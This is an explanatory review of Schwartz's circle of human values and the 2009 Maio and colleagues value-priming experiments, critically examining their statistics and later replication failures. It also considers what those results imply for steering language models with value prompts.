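# Human value priming experiments and what they predict about steering language models with value prompts

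## The circle of human values and what it predicts when one value is activated

A company that sells a career-coaching assistant might instruct its language model to value achievement, which might also make the model less benevolent, though nobody asked for that. A psychological theory predicts this side effect in people, because pursuing achievement tends to get in the way of benevolence, so raising one value should lower the other. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) tested this experimentally. Whether such experiments help predict how a prompted model will behave depends on how well the human results hold up, and on whether a model that shows the same pattern does so for the same reasons.

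### Ten values in a fixed order

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out the theory in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), with evidence from 20 countries. The theory defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations and guides a person's choices. Attitudes and norms are narrower, since they usually concern particular actions or objects. People also rank their values, and the ranking matters more than which values they hold, because nearly everyone cares about security to some degree but only some people put it ahead of pleasure.

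*Basic Human Values*, a later overview by Schwartz, derives ten values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so security at the bottom borders power at the top.

| Value | Goal | Typical items | Value group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority | Self-enhancement |
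| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Ambitious, capable | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life | Shared by self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, creativity | Openness to change |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice | Self-transcendence |
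| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Helpful, loyal | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Devout, humble | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others or break rules | Obedient, polite | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Social order, family security | Conservation |

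An employee who tries to get promoted acts on self-enhancement, and one who stays late to help a colleague acts on self-transcendence. Someone who leaves a steady job to travel acts on openness to change, and someone who keeps up their family's religious customs acts on conservation.

Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive. Power and achievement both aim at social esteem, for instance, while tradition and conformity both subordinate the self to what others expect. Opposing values conflict when someone has to act and cannot serve both. An employee whose boss asks for something objectionable can comply, which serves conformity and security, or refuse, which serves self-direction. The conflict does not depend on the words having opposite meanings. Bardi, Lee and colleagues point out in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that "freedom" and "obedient" sit on opposite sides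 of the circle without being antonyms.

### How the circle came out of questionnaires

Schwartz based the circle on survey data as well as reasoning about motives. According to *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, he and Wolfgang Bilsky started with an older survey by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, in which respondents ranked two lists of 18 values. They computed the correlation between each pair of values across respondents, then used a scaling procedure to plot the values as points on a map, with more positively correlated values closer together. The points on this map formed a circle.

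Most later evidence comes from two questionnaires that Schwartz and colleagues built for the theory. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 or 57 items, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", and respondents rate each as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). A value's score is the average rating of its items; hedonism has three items and universalism has eight. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is less abstract. It describes 40 people in a sentence or two each ("It is important to him to be rich") and asks respondents how much each person is like them, on six steps from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz wanted to reach children from age 11 and people without Western schooling, and to check that the circle did not depend on a single way of asking about values.

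The circle has held up across many countries, but not uniformly. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, retested it because the usual scaling methods tend to produce circles. They collected 318 sets of correlations from 88 studies, covering 251,239 people, and sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns. In three clusters the circle fitted well, with the values in roughly the expected order. In two it clearly failed, because openness and self-enhancement values bunched together on one side, and conservation and self-transcendence values on the other. In those two clusters, achievement and benevolence still lie apart, but stimulation is much closer to achievement than the quarter turn the circle predicts.

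Opposite values on the circle are also less opposed than the word suggests. In the three well-fitting clusters, the estimated correlation between opposite points lay between −.20 and .04. On these figures, people who prize achievement value benevolence only slightly less than other people do, if at all. This is partly because some respondents rate everything as important. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found that between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive in five samples of raw ratings. Researchers therefore usually centre the scores, subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. Schwartz defends this by arguing that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and hence on their relative importance.

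Centring makes the other nine values appear to fall when only one rises. Suppose a person's achievement score rises by one point and nothing else changes. The average of the ten scores rises by 0.1, so centred achievement rises by 0.9 and each of the other nine centred scores, including benevolence, falls by 0.1. A small fall in centred benevolence is therefore evidence of conflict with achievement only if benevolence falls further than the values a quarter turn from achievement on the circle.

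### From differences between people to change within one person

All of this evidence compares people with one another. In one of Schwartz's own studies, ninety participants in Israel filled in the Schwartz Value Survey and then chose how to divide money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Benevolence correlated most positively with the cooperative choice (.38) and power most negatively (−.37), with the other values in between, roughly in their order around the circle. Among participants who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with between 35% and 43% in the other groups. The study didn't change anyone's values, and Schwartz acknowledges that such studies are correlational even though the reasoning behind them is causal.

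Even if people high in value A tend to be low in value B, raising A in one person may not lower B and could even raise it. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a hypothetical example in which coffee makes every person more neurotic, yet coffee drinkers are less neurotic on average than abstainers because calm people worry less about their health and drink more coffee. In real reaction-time tasks, faster people tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying. According to *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026), patterns between people also hold within a person only if the same statistical model describes everyone and its properties stay constant over time. Human values are unlikely to meet either condition exactly.

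Correlations across people could overstate or understate how much two values conflict within one person. Competitive schools and workplaces might produce people who are high in achievement and low in benevolence even if the two values aren't linked within a person, in which case raising achievement would leave benevolence unchanged. Or the conflict within a person might be stronger than the weak correlations suggest, because people's habit of rating every value highly hides it.

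The theory offers two reasons to expect a link within the person, one slow and one fast. Bardi and colleagues, who later tracked people's values over time, describe the slow one. Someone who comes to care more about both conformity and self-direction will keep facing situations where the two conflict, and will eventually care less about one of them to escape the discomfort. They note that this may take time. Maio and colleagues propose the fast one. Thinking about achievement puts a person in a self-enhancing frame of mind, which reduces the concern for others that benevolence requires. The person might then see an opportunity to help as an interruption. Only the fast mechanism could produce an effect within a single laboratory session.

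### Four predictions and a formula

Maio and colleagues drew out what the circle implies for an intervention on one value. With achievement as the target value, the predictions are these:

1. Achievement itself rises.
2. Its neighbours, power and hedonism, rise too, even if nobody mentions them.
3. Benevolence, on the opposite side, falls. This is suppression of the opposite.
4. Orthogonal values, about a quarter turn away, stay where they were.

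Rokeach had already expected that changing one value would disturb others, but he could not predict which. The circle does predict which, and that makes untargeted values the most informative ones to measure, since a rise in achievement after an intervention about achievement could be mere compliance. The fourth prediction gets the least attention, partly because it predicts no effect, and Maio and colleagues set it aside in their priming experiments to concentrate on compatible and opposing values. It is still needed, because if every value except the target falls, the fall in the opposing value can't be attributed to its opposition to the target.

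A simple formula puts numbers on the pattern:

expected shift in a value = k × cos(angle between that value and the target)

Here k is the size of the rise in the target value. The cosine is 1 at an angle of zero, 0 at a quarter turn and −1 at a half turn, so the formula gives all four predictions. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cosine for the expected similarity between any two values. It studies activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations. Using the cosine to predict shifts also requires assuming that activating a value moves the others in proportion to their similarity to it. There is some precedent for this in the human data, as Maio and colleagues note that correlations between the ten values and other variables often trace a sine wave around the circle.

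With ten values at equal distances, neighbours are 36 degrees apart. If an intervention raises achievement by half a point, the formula gives:

| Value | Angle from achievement | Cosine | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0° | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Power, hedonism | 36° | 0.81 | +0.40 |
| Security, stimulation | 72° | 0.31 | +0.15 |
| Conformity, self-direction | 108° | −0.31 | −0.15 |
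| Tradition, universalism | 144° | −0.81 | −0.40 |
| Benevolence | 180° | −1.00 | −0.50 |

The ten shifts add up to zero, so the formula describes relative importance and suits centred scores. On raw ratings, a person could raise achievement without lowering anything else. No value sits at exactly 90 degrees from achievement, so the formula predicts no change only in averages, as when the small rise in stimulation cancels the small fall in self-direction.

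These numbers depend on assumptions that Schwartz's theory does not make. As Steinmetz and colleagues stress, the theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them, and it gives tradition and conformity the same angle. With nine equally spaced positions instead of ten, benevolence and universalism both lie 160 degrees from achievement and share the largest predicted fall, about 0.47 each. The fair test of the theory is therefore whether shifts decline steadily with distance from the target. A mismatch with the exact cosines is a reason to doubt equal spacing or proportional shifts before doubting the circle.

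### Ways of activating a value

Value priming brings a value to mind through an incidental task, such as unscrambling sentences that contain words like "ambitious" and "successful", before the researcher measures something else. Participants are not supposed to notice the connection. Schwartz expects even a chance encounter with such words in a puzzle to make a value more accessible, but adds that the value may lead to behaviour if it already ranks high for that person. On this view, priming activates people's existing priorities rather than creating new ones.

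Rokeach devised value self-confrontation to change value priorities themselves. The researcher shows people that they rank values differently from a group they care about. This makes them dissatisfied with themselves, and they revise their ranking to remove the dissatisfaction.

Value prompts for language models are more explicit than the primes used with people. A system prompt is a set of instructions, placed before a conversation, that sets how the model should behave. A persona instruction tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person. Either becomes a value prompt when it says that the model or its persona holds a given value. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) uses the wording "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a sentence that explains what power means in Schwartz's theory. The model then answers a questionnaire such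 as the Portrait Values Questionnaire with that definition still in its context, so the procedure is closer to briefing an actor than to priming a participant. The natural comparison is the unprompted baseline, the same model's scores with no value prompt or persona instruction, which corresponds to the control group that unscrambles neutral sentences.

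## The 2009 experiments: activating one value and measuring its opposite

### What earlier studies had measured

Earlier priming experiments mostly activated one value and then measured behaviour that plainly expressed it. In Macrae and Johnston's *Help, I need somebody* (1998), participants primed with helpfulness were more likely to help the experimenter after a minor accident in the laboratory, as long as helping was easy. The effect disappeared when something in the surroundings discouraged helping or when participants had a competing goal in mind.

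John Bargh and colleagues ran a similar experiment on achievement in 2001. Participants saw either achievement words, such as "strive" and "attain", or neutral words, and then searched for hidden words in a grid of letters. Those who had seen the achievement words found more. Woodfield's review of 54 value-priming experiments, in *Effects of Priming Social Values on Behaviours Related to Obsessionality* (2014), describes two more results from Bargh's team. Achievement words also led people to keep working past a time limit, and to carry on with a word puzzle when they could have switched to a more enjoyable task with cartoons. Harris, Coburn and colleagues later repeated the performance experiments and did not find the effect (*Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, 2013).

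The closest precedent for the idea that priming one value suppresses its opposite came from research on money. According to *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, Vohs, Mead and Goode reported in 2006 that reminders of money made people work harder on difficult tasks and less willing to help others. This fits Schwartz's theory, which places wealth and helpfulness on opposite sides of the value circle. But Maio and colleagues point out that priming researchers had no theory for predicting which behaviours a prime would reduce. Maio's team wanted to use the circle to make those predictions.

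### How fast people rate pairs of values

Two of the team had already used reaction times to test the circle. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values: Inter-value structure in memory*, asked 44 students to rate the importance of two values in quick succession, for 20 pairs, and timed the second rating. If the circle describes how people store values in memory, rating one value should speed up the rating of a related one, whether the two are compatible or in conflict. The students were faster when the two values were close together or opposed on the circle than when they were unrelated.

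A second experiment asked 52 students which value in each pair mattered more to them. The closer the two values were on the circle, the longer the students took to choose, presumably because people care about neighbouring values to a similar degree. A third experiment, with 48 students, tested whether the original results could be explained by words such as "ambitious" and "loyal" being related in meaning. The students repeated the original rating task and then judged how related in meaning each pair was. They did rate values faster when the words were related, but they were still fast on both neighbouring and opposite values after the researchers controlled for meaning.

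The evidence for opposites is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Every participant saw essentially the same 20 word pairs, and only two (honest with intelligent, ambitious with loyal) came from the values furthest apart on the circle. The analysis accounted for some people being faster than others, but not for some word pairs being easier, so a few unusual words could have produced part of the curve.

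Even at face value, the finding counts against the simple idea that activating one value suppresses its opposite by making it harder to think of. If rating "ambitious" makes "loyal" quicker to rate, then activating achievement makes benevolence easier to think of. Any fall in benevolent behaviour would therefore need another explanation.

### Experiment 1: students revise their rankings

All five of the 2009 experiments used undergraduates at Cardiff University. In Experiment 1, 175 of them ranked 16 values, four from each value group, from most to least important. Most then went through value self-confrontation, in which they compared their rankings with invented average rankings for students at their university. The invented rankings put the four values of one group in the top four places. The participants read a short account of what people with such values care about, then explained in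 writing why students put those values first. A control group memorised terms from a passage about memory.

Everyone then ranked 16 new values. For instance, students who had seen loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace at the top now ranked forgiveness, honesty, social justice and broad-mindedness alongside 12 values from the other groups. Any change therefore showed up in values that the feedback had not mentioned.

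The table gives the average change in rank for each value group, minus the change in the control group. Positive numbers mean the value group moved up. The last column shows how far the opposite group would have fallen if all the values outside the promoted group had fallen equally.

| Group promoted | Promoted group | Opposite group | Orthogonal groups | Opposite group, if the loss were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
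| Self-transcendence | +2.40 | −2.35 | Openness −0.31, conservation +0.33 | −0.80 |
| Self-enhancement | +2.58 | −2.43 | Openness −0.06, conservation −0.36 | −0.86 |
| Openness to change | +2.22 | −1.81 | Self-transcendence −0.24, self-enhancement −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Conservation | +2.69 | −2.35 | Self-transcendence +0.27, self-enhancement −0.34 | −0.90 |

These results match the circle almost perfectly. The promoted value group and its opposite differed significantly from the control group in all four conditions, while the orthogonal value groups did not differ significantly in any.

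The trouble is that a ranking forces some values down whenever others go up. Before subtracting the control group, the self-transcendence values rose by an average of 2.34 places each when the feedback promoted them. Four values rising by 2.34 places gain 9.36 places between them, so the other 12 must lose 9.36 places, or 0.78 each if the loss is even. In fact self-enhancement values fell by 2.60, openness values fell by 0.13 and conservation values rose by 0.38. The four changes add up to −0.01, which is zero apart from rounding. (In the self-enhancement condition they add up to −0.35, which is impossible if everyone used each rank exactly once, so some students probably skipped or repeated ranks.)

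Maio and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that it cannot fully explain their results, because only the opposing values fell significantly. This reply is good, though limited. When some values rise in a ranking, others must fall, but not necessarily the opposing ones. A loss spread evenly across the other values would account for less than half of each fall in the opposing group. Students also could not have copied the pattern from the feedback, which gave opposing and unrelated values the same average rank of about 10.5.

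The same pattern appeared for all four groups and in both directions, and it is hard to think of a starting order of the values that would produce all of it. Starting order could matter because a value that climbs the list pushes down only the values it overtakes. If self-enhancement values started just above self-transcendence values, they would take most of the loss when self-transcendence values rose.

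The rankings still cannot show that anyone came to care less about the opposing values, only that wealth and authority fell relative to creativity and obedience. The same ranks would result if a student came to care much more about forgiveness and slightly more about creativity and obedience, while caring about wealth exactly as much as before. Raw ratings could separate these cases, and Maio and colleagues call for other ways of measuring the change. The rises and falls were nearly equal, but that is no extra evidence, because when the orthogonal groups keep their ranks, the opposing group must fall by as much as the primed group rises.

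The effects are also large enough to treat with some caution. With about 33 students in each condition, the changes in the promoted and opposite groups were roughly two standard deviations, which is enormous. The procedure was not subtle, though, as students were told what their peers valued, had to explain why, and then immediately ranked the values again. Some may have just wanted to fit in. Rokeach's original procedure had produced changes that lasted more than six months, but the 2009 experiment measured changes only within the session.

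### Experiments 2 to 4: tradition, security and their opposites

The other four experiments primed values instead of trying to change them, and measured what people did next. Each had a control group. If people primed with security clean up more than people primed with self-direction, the security prime may have made them cleaner, or the self-direction prime may have made them messier. Only the second would show that priming a value suppresses its opposite, and detecting it requires a comparison with the control group.

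In Experiment 2, 116 students unscrambled sentences about stimulation, tradition or furniture. They then compared themselves with the average student at their university on 20 positive traits and 20 negative ones. Most people rate themselves above average. Maio and colleagues expected stimulation to strengthen this tendency and tradition, which includes humility, to weaken it.

The primes made no significant difference to ratings on the positive traits. On the negative traits, where a higher score means denying more faults, the averages were 109.56 after the tradition prime, 116.62 in the control group and 121.39 after the stimulation prime. A score of 100 means "average" on every trait, so even the tradition group, which was primed with humility, thought they had fewer faults than their peers. The theory had not predicted this difference between positive and negative traits, but the researchers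 suggest that boasting about strengths may be too basic a habit for a brief prime to shift, while denying faults is more flexible.

In the published tests, both primes differed significantly from the control group, with t values of 2.97 and 2.09. (A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and it usually needs to be about 2 to be significant.) These values look too large. The journal article labels the spread of each average as a standard deviation. *The Motivational and Emotional Dynamics of Social Values* (Cheung, 2010), a co-author's doctoral thesis that also reports Experiments 2 to 4, labels the same figures as standard errors, and the arithmetic supports that label. Dividing the differences by those standard errors gives about 1.7 for tradition and 1.2 for stimulation, neither of which is significant. Only the difference between the two primes would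 be significant, at about 3.0. The researchers may have used an error term based on differences between each person's two scores, which would give larger t values, but the article does not say whether they did.

The rise in self-flattery after priming stimulation may also have another explanation. Maio and colleagues note that stimulation lies almost next to self-enhancement on the circle, and self-enhancement involves thinking well of oneself. Priming stimulation could have increased self-flattery by activating self-enhancement, without suppressing tradition at all.

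Experiment 3 measured physical behaviour. Fifty-eight students unscrambled sentences about security, self-direction or clothing, and then did several tasks with a slightly leaky pen. In one, they coloured in a dolphin with old, sticky crayons. Cleaning wipes and tissues lay on the desk. Students scored 4 if they asked for a new pen or used a wipe during the first task, 3 if they did so while colouring, 2 if they used a wipe only at the end, and 1 if they did neither. The average scores were 3.21 after security, 2.84 in the control group and 2.30 after self-direction.

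Schwartz's scheme places cleanliness under security, which makes sense if it is seen as part of safety and social order. The security prime mentioned cleanliness directly. The sentences that Cheung reprints include "Make sure your hands are clean" and one about hygiene preventing disease. More cleaning in the security group could therefore be a response to these reminders, whether or not the students' other values changed. The self-direction sentences, which covered topics such as freedom and imagination, did not mention cleaning, so they provide a fairer test of an indirect effect.

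Experiment 4 primed the same two values in a different way, with 60 students, and measured curiosity, which expresses self-direction. Students memorised a table that paired values with positive adjectives and everyday objects with neutral ones. After they recalled what they could, the experimenter pointed out that the words fell into categories, including "social concepts", and gave them a second table to memorise. They then worked through 48 quiz questions and marked the ones whose answers they wanted to learn more about. The curiosity score was the number of marked questions divided by the number they could not answer. It averaged 0.46 after the self-direction prime, 0.36 in the control group and 0.24 after the security prime.

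In both experiments the two opposing primes differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The comparisons that bear on suppression came closest to significance, both at p = .08. Maio and colleagues point out that these would be significant with a one-tailed test (p = .04), which they consider justified because they had predicted the direction. That is defensible but generous, and each result depends on the choice of test. The groups of about 20 people were also too small to reliably detect an effect of half a standard deviation, which would reach the usual threshold only about one time in three.

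### Experiment 5: achievement against benevolence

The best-known of the five experiments, and the closest to the career-coaching example, tested the opposing values of achievement and benevolence, measuring a behaviour for each. First, 112 students did the same kind of memory task with achievement words ("ambitious", "capable"), benevolence words ("forgiving", "helpful") or food items. They then had five minutes to find 24 words hidden in a grid of letters. Finally, the researcher said he needed to run more experiments but had no money to pay for them, and asked whether they would volunteer for one lasting between 10 minutes and two hours.

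The volunteering measure came from *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001), which studied whether thinking about the reasons for a value makes people act on it. Cardiff students already spent 20 hours a year in experiments for course credit, so they had little to gain from another, which made volunteering a reasonable sign of helpfulness.

The article reports both behaviours as standard scores, which makes effect sizes easy to calculate. Each effect size below is the difference between two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation of those groups. Each value group had 36 students, and the control group had 35.

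| Comparison | Words found | Time volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement prime against control | +0.96 | −0.90 |
| Benevolence prime against control | −0.47 | +1.22 |
| Achievement prime against benevolence prime | +1.44 | −1.99 |

By convention, 0.8 is already a large effect. The last figure means that, if the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen student from the benevolence group would volunteer for longer than one from the achievement group about 92% of the time. The words on the memory sheet would account for about 43% of the variation in volunteering, and everything else, including how busy, kind or short of money each student was, would account for the rest. In Schwartz's money-dividing study, people's own ratings of benevolence explained only about 14% of the variation in cooperation. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the behaviours differ and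 the experiment pushed people towards opposite values, but one would expect a person's lasting values to matter more than a few minutes of memorising.

These effects are too large to be plausible estimates of what such a short task typically does. Maio and colleagues describe the effects they were studying as small to moderate when they explain the weaker results of Experiments 3 and 4. Chance may have inflated the numbers, as it tends to do in small samples. The researcher who asked for volunteers could also have influenced the answers if he knew which words each student had memorised, and the article does not say whether he did. In Experiment 4, which used almost the same priming task, the differences from the control group were about 0.4 for self-direction and 0.6 for security.

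The order of the experiments adds to the doubt. The article presents Experiment 5 as a follow-up that extends the others to a new part of the circle, but Cheung describes it as the earlier study and the experiments on tradition and security as its extension. If Cheung is right, the largest effects came first and the attempts to extend them produced much weaker ones.

### How much of this is suppression?

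The next table separates the comparisons for each primed behaviour. It gives the t values reported in the paper, except for the comparison between the two opposing primes in Experiment 2, which is calculated from the reported averages and standard errors. The "matching" prime is the one that activates the value the behaviour expresses.

| Behaviour | Between opposing primes | Matching prime against control | Opposing prime against control |
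|---|---|---|---|
| Modesty about faults (Experiment 2) | 3.04 (p < .01) | 2.97 (p < .01) | 2.09 (p < .05) |
| Cleanliness (Experiment 3) | 2.93 (p < .01) | 1.17 (p = .24) | 1.74 (p = .08) |
| Curiosity (Experiment 4) | 3.13 (p < .01) | 1.35 (p = .18) | 1.78 (p = .08) |
| Words found (Experiment 5) | 6.46 (p < .001) | 4.54 (p < .001) | 1.88 (p = .07) |
| Time volunteered (Experiment 5) | 8.19 (p < .001) | 5.05 (p < .001) | 3.06 (p < .01) |

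The evidence for suppression is in the last column, where two of the five results are significant as printed. One of those, the result on modesty, is not significant when recalculated from the article's own figures. Volunteering after the achievement prime is therefore the only clear case in which activating one value reduced behaviour tied to its opposite.

The near misses are still evidence, since all of them point in the predicted direction. Several weak results that agree are better evidence than any one of them alone, provided the researchers reported every experiment they ran. But a reader who remembers only that "priming one value suppresses its opposite" is probably thinking of the results in the middle columns, which provide much of the evidence's strength.

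Participants might also have guessed the purpose of the experiments and acted accordingly. To check for this, the researchers ended each session with a funnel debriefing, an interview that moves from broad questions, such as whether the participant had thought of any hypotheses, to more pointed ones. They excluded nine of the 175 students in Experiment 1 and five of the 112 in Experiment 5 for being suspicious. Cheung reports that nobody in Experiment 2 voiced a relevant suspicion.

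This makes deliberate playing along less likely, though people do not always admit to suspicion, especially when they take part for money or course credit. A debriefing also detects only suspicions that participants can put into words. Someone who has just memorised "helpful" and "forgiving" next to flattering adjectives may feel that the friendly answer to a request is yes, without forming any theory about the experiment. The words were visible throughout, and the memory task drew attention to them as a category.

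### Why activating one value might weaken another

Maio and colleagues argue that thinking about achievement puts people in a self-enhancing frame of mind, which makes them less helpful and should also make them see a word puzzle as a chance to succeed. This explanation is reasonable, but none of the experiments tested it directly, for instance by asking participants how they saw the puzzle or the request. The priming experiments also did not measure values after the prime, so even the clearest result, a drop in helping, does not show whether benevolence became less important to participants.

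The reaction times from 2007 create a further difficulty because they suggest that an opposing value comes to mind more easily. Cheung proposes that people inhibit the behaviour and not the idea, so priming achievement can bring helpfulness to mind while still holding back the impulse to help. Cheung compares this to attention experiments in which people respond more slowly to something they have just had to ignore. The analogy is loose, because participants in those experiments had seen the thing they ignored, whereas nobody in the achievement group had seen a benevolence word during the priming task.

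The circle may not be needed to explain the achievement half of the results. *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, a philosophical discussion of Bargh's experiment, suggests that achievement words could make effective search strategies come to mind first, or could make people consciously want to do well. In the second case, the prime would work much like a hint from the experimenter. This could explain why students found more words after the achievement prime but not, on its own, why they would volunteer less.

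Maio and colleagues raise another possibility, that values conflict when people have trouble seeing them as means to the same larger goal. Wealth and social power easily serve a common goal, while wealth and helpfulness usually don't. But someone who has just read a list of philanthropists might see wealth as a way of helping, while someone who has read a list of corporate leaders might not. If this is right, the conflict between two values depends partly on context and can't be predicted from their positions on the circle alone.

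It is also possible that any active value reduces behaviour tied to any other value, not just its opposite. Macrae and Johnston had already found that a competing goal could cancel the effect of a helpfulness prime, and their explanation did not require that goal to be the opposite of helpfulness. Such general competition would produce the whole pattern of Experiment 5: achievement words would reduce volunteering, benevolence words would reduce success at the puzzle, and each prime would increase behaviour tied to its own value.

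Priming an orthogonal value would have distinguished the two explanations. Maio and colleagues did not include such a prime, but they expected it to give about the same results as the control words. A fourth group in Experiment 5 could have memorised a mixture of stimulation and self-direction words, such as "daring" and "creativity". If the circle is right, this group would have volunteered about as much time as the students who memorised food items, but if any active value crowds out the rest, they would have volunteered less, much like the achievement group.

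## What happened when priming studies were repeated, 2012 to 2026

Nobody appears to have published a close replication of any of the five 2009 experiments, meaning one that follows the original materials and procedure as nearly as possible. The available evidence comes from other attempts to prime values, repeats of the experiments that Maio and colleagues built on, and priming research in general. Most of it gives reason to doubt the results of the four priming experiments. It has much less bearing on Experiment 1, which used value self-confrontation instead of primes.

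By 2013, Harris and colleagues could cite four recent papers reporting failed attempts to reproduce priming effects. One paper described an attempt to prime honesty, which Schwartz lists under benevolence. The dispute is about social priming, in which reading a few words is supposed to change how people judge others or how they behave. Psychologists have reproduced other priming effects many times, such as people recognising the word "doctor" faster when they have just read "nurse". The 2007 reaction-time experiments on pairs of values are closer to this word-recognition effect, so the failures to reproduce social priming count only slightly against them, but Experiments 2 to 5 are social priming.

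### Direct attempts to prime values

The preprint *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* comes closest to a direct test. The researchers preregistered both studies, filing their plans before collecting data so that they could not quietly change them to suit the results. They tried several established priming methods, first on a large online sample and then on a sample of the general population, and measured personal values and behaviour or intentions. Neither study found a strong and consistent effect of priming on values, behaviour or intentions. People's values did correlate with their choices, as in earlier research, but the researchers warn that such correlations cannot show that values cause behaviour.

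The phrase "strong and consistent" does not rule out a weak effect, or one that appears with only some priming methods. The abstract also gives no separate result for opposing values, so it is not direct evidence about whether priming a value suppresses its opposites. But if the primes did not reliably shift the values they targeted, there is little reason to expect them to have shifted the opposing ones.

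Pathak and Jia (2024), in *Exploring the influence of human values on perceptions of immigration*, ran a similar test on 250 psychology students in the United States. Students in each group of fifty unscrambled eight sentences about universalism, benevolence, power, achievement or no particular value. The universalism sentences used words such as "fair" and "tolerant". The students then rated the importance of all ten values and answered questions about whether they saw immigrants as a threat. Pathak and Jia also cite a value-priming study by Fischer and Karl with the same outcome, which is probably the preprint above.

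The primes did not change the values. The table gives the average rating of each primed value and the difference from the control group in standard deviations, calculated from the printed averages.

| Primed value | Rating after the prime | Rating in the control group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 6.14 | 5.69 | +0.24 |
| Benevolence | 6.80 | 6.78 | +0.01 |
| Achievement | 6.57 | 6.53 | +0.03 |
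| Power | 3.78 | 3.94 | −0.08 |

With fifty people per group, each of these effects has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. The study therefore can't rule out small effects, but it makes large ones unlikely. The reporting is also careless. Pathak and Jia say the rating scale ran from 1 to 7, but ratings averaging 6.80 on that scale cannot have a standard deviation much above 1.1. The article reports 1.55, so the real scale was probably longer. Some of the reported t and p values also don't match, although none is close to significance.

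Priming also failed to shift attitudes as the theory predicts. Pathak and Jia expected students primed with universalism to feel least threatened by immigrants, and those primed with power to feel most threatened. The universalism group had the highest average threat score (3.22) and the achievement group the lowest (2.95), though the groups did not differ significantly. Across all the students, correlations between values and threat matched the value circle's predictions but were weak, between .13 and .17 in size. Students who rated universalism and benevolence highly felt less threatened, and those who rated power and achievement highly felt more threatened. This is another example of the gap between lasting differences among people and change within one person, since the predicted pattern appeared only in the differences among people.

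The study's design may explain why the prime didn't affect answers about immigrants. Students took the value survey between the prime and those questions, so they had all just thought about all ten values, which may have erased the prime's effect. That can't explain why the survey itself showed no effect, since it came straight after the prime. The survey could also have properly tested suppression, because students primed with achievement rated benevolence too, but Pathak and Jia compared only the primed values with the control group.

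### Achievement, professors, hostility and money

Experiment 5 took its puzzle measure from Bargh's work on achievement, so the two repeats of that work by Harris and colleagues are the closest evidence on that half of the result. To blind the experimenter, a person with no other role in the study folded and taped the priming puzzles, each participant drew one from a box, and the experimenter waited outside until a bell rang. In the first repeat, 98 students searched for 30 hidden words. Those primed with achievement words found 17.8 on average and those given neutral words found 19.4, a difference of −0.24 standard deviations, opposite to the predicted direction. The second repeat, with 66 students, added a five-minute delay, which had more than doubled the effect in Bargh's experiments. The two groups averaged 19.28 and 19.29 words.

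Bargh's original effect was about 0.70, and the two repeats had a 93% and an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. Pooling the two repeats gives an effect of about −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.15. The corresponding figure in Experiment 5 was 0.96.

There are two reasons not to treat this as a direct refutation. Harris's team had to rebuild most of the materials because Bargh no longer had them, and Bargh suggested that the experimenter's absence from the room might matter. More importantly, the students in Experiment 5 memorised achievement words paired with flattering adjectives, which is a stronger prime than finding seven words in a grid. Harris and colleagues also note that they would probably have missed a true effect of 0.20, but Bargh and Maio's team would also have missed an effect of that size most of the time.

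A related finding also failed to replicate. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people primed with the word "professor" scored 13% better on a trivia test than those primed with "soccer hooligans". Harris and colleagues recount that David Shanks and others ran nine studies with 475 participants and could not reproduce the effect. In *Registered Replication Report* (2018), O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues repeated the comparison across many laboratories and found no overall difference.

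The hostility result matters more for Experiments 2 and 3 because it used the same sentence-unscrambling task. Srull and Wyer reported in 1979 that people who unscrambled hostile sentences then saw an ambiguous character called Donald as more hostile. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer* (2018) pooled repeats from many laboratories. Participants whose sentences were 80% hostile rated Donald 0.08 of a scale point more hostile than those whose sentences were 20% hostile. On a second measure, which used a list of ambiguous behaviours, the difference was also 0.08 but in the opposite direction. The first difference was just significant, but the researchers concluded that the method does not produce an effect that is "practically and routinely detectable". Reading hostile words is also more closely related to judging a stranger as hostile than reading about national security is to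 reaching for a cleaning wipe.

Money priming was the closest precedent for suppression, since reminders of money seemed to make people less helpful. Doug Rohrer, one of Harris's co-authors, led four experiments, published in 2015, testing another prominent result, that reminders of money increase support for free markets. His team followed the original procedures closely and used large samples, but did not find the effect. These experiments did not test helpfulness, so they weaken the precedent only indirectly.

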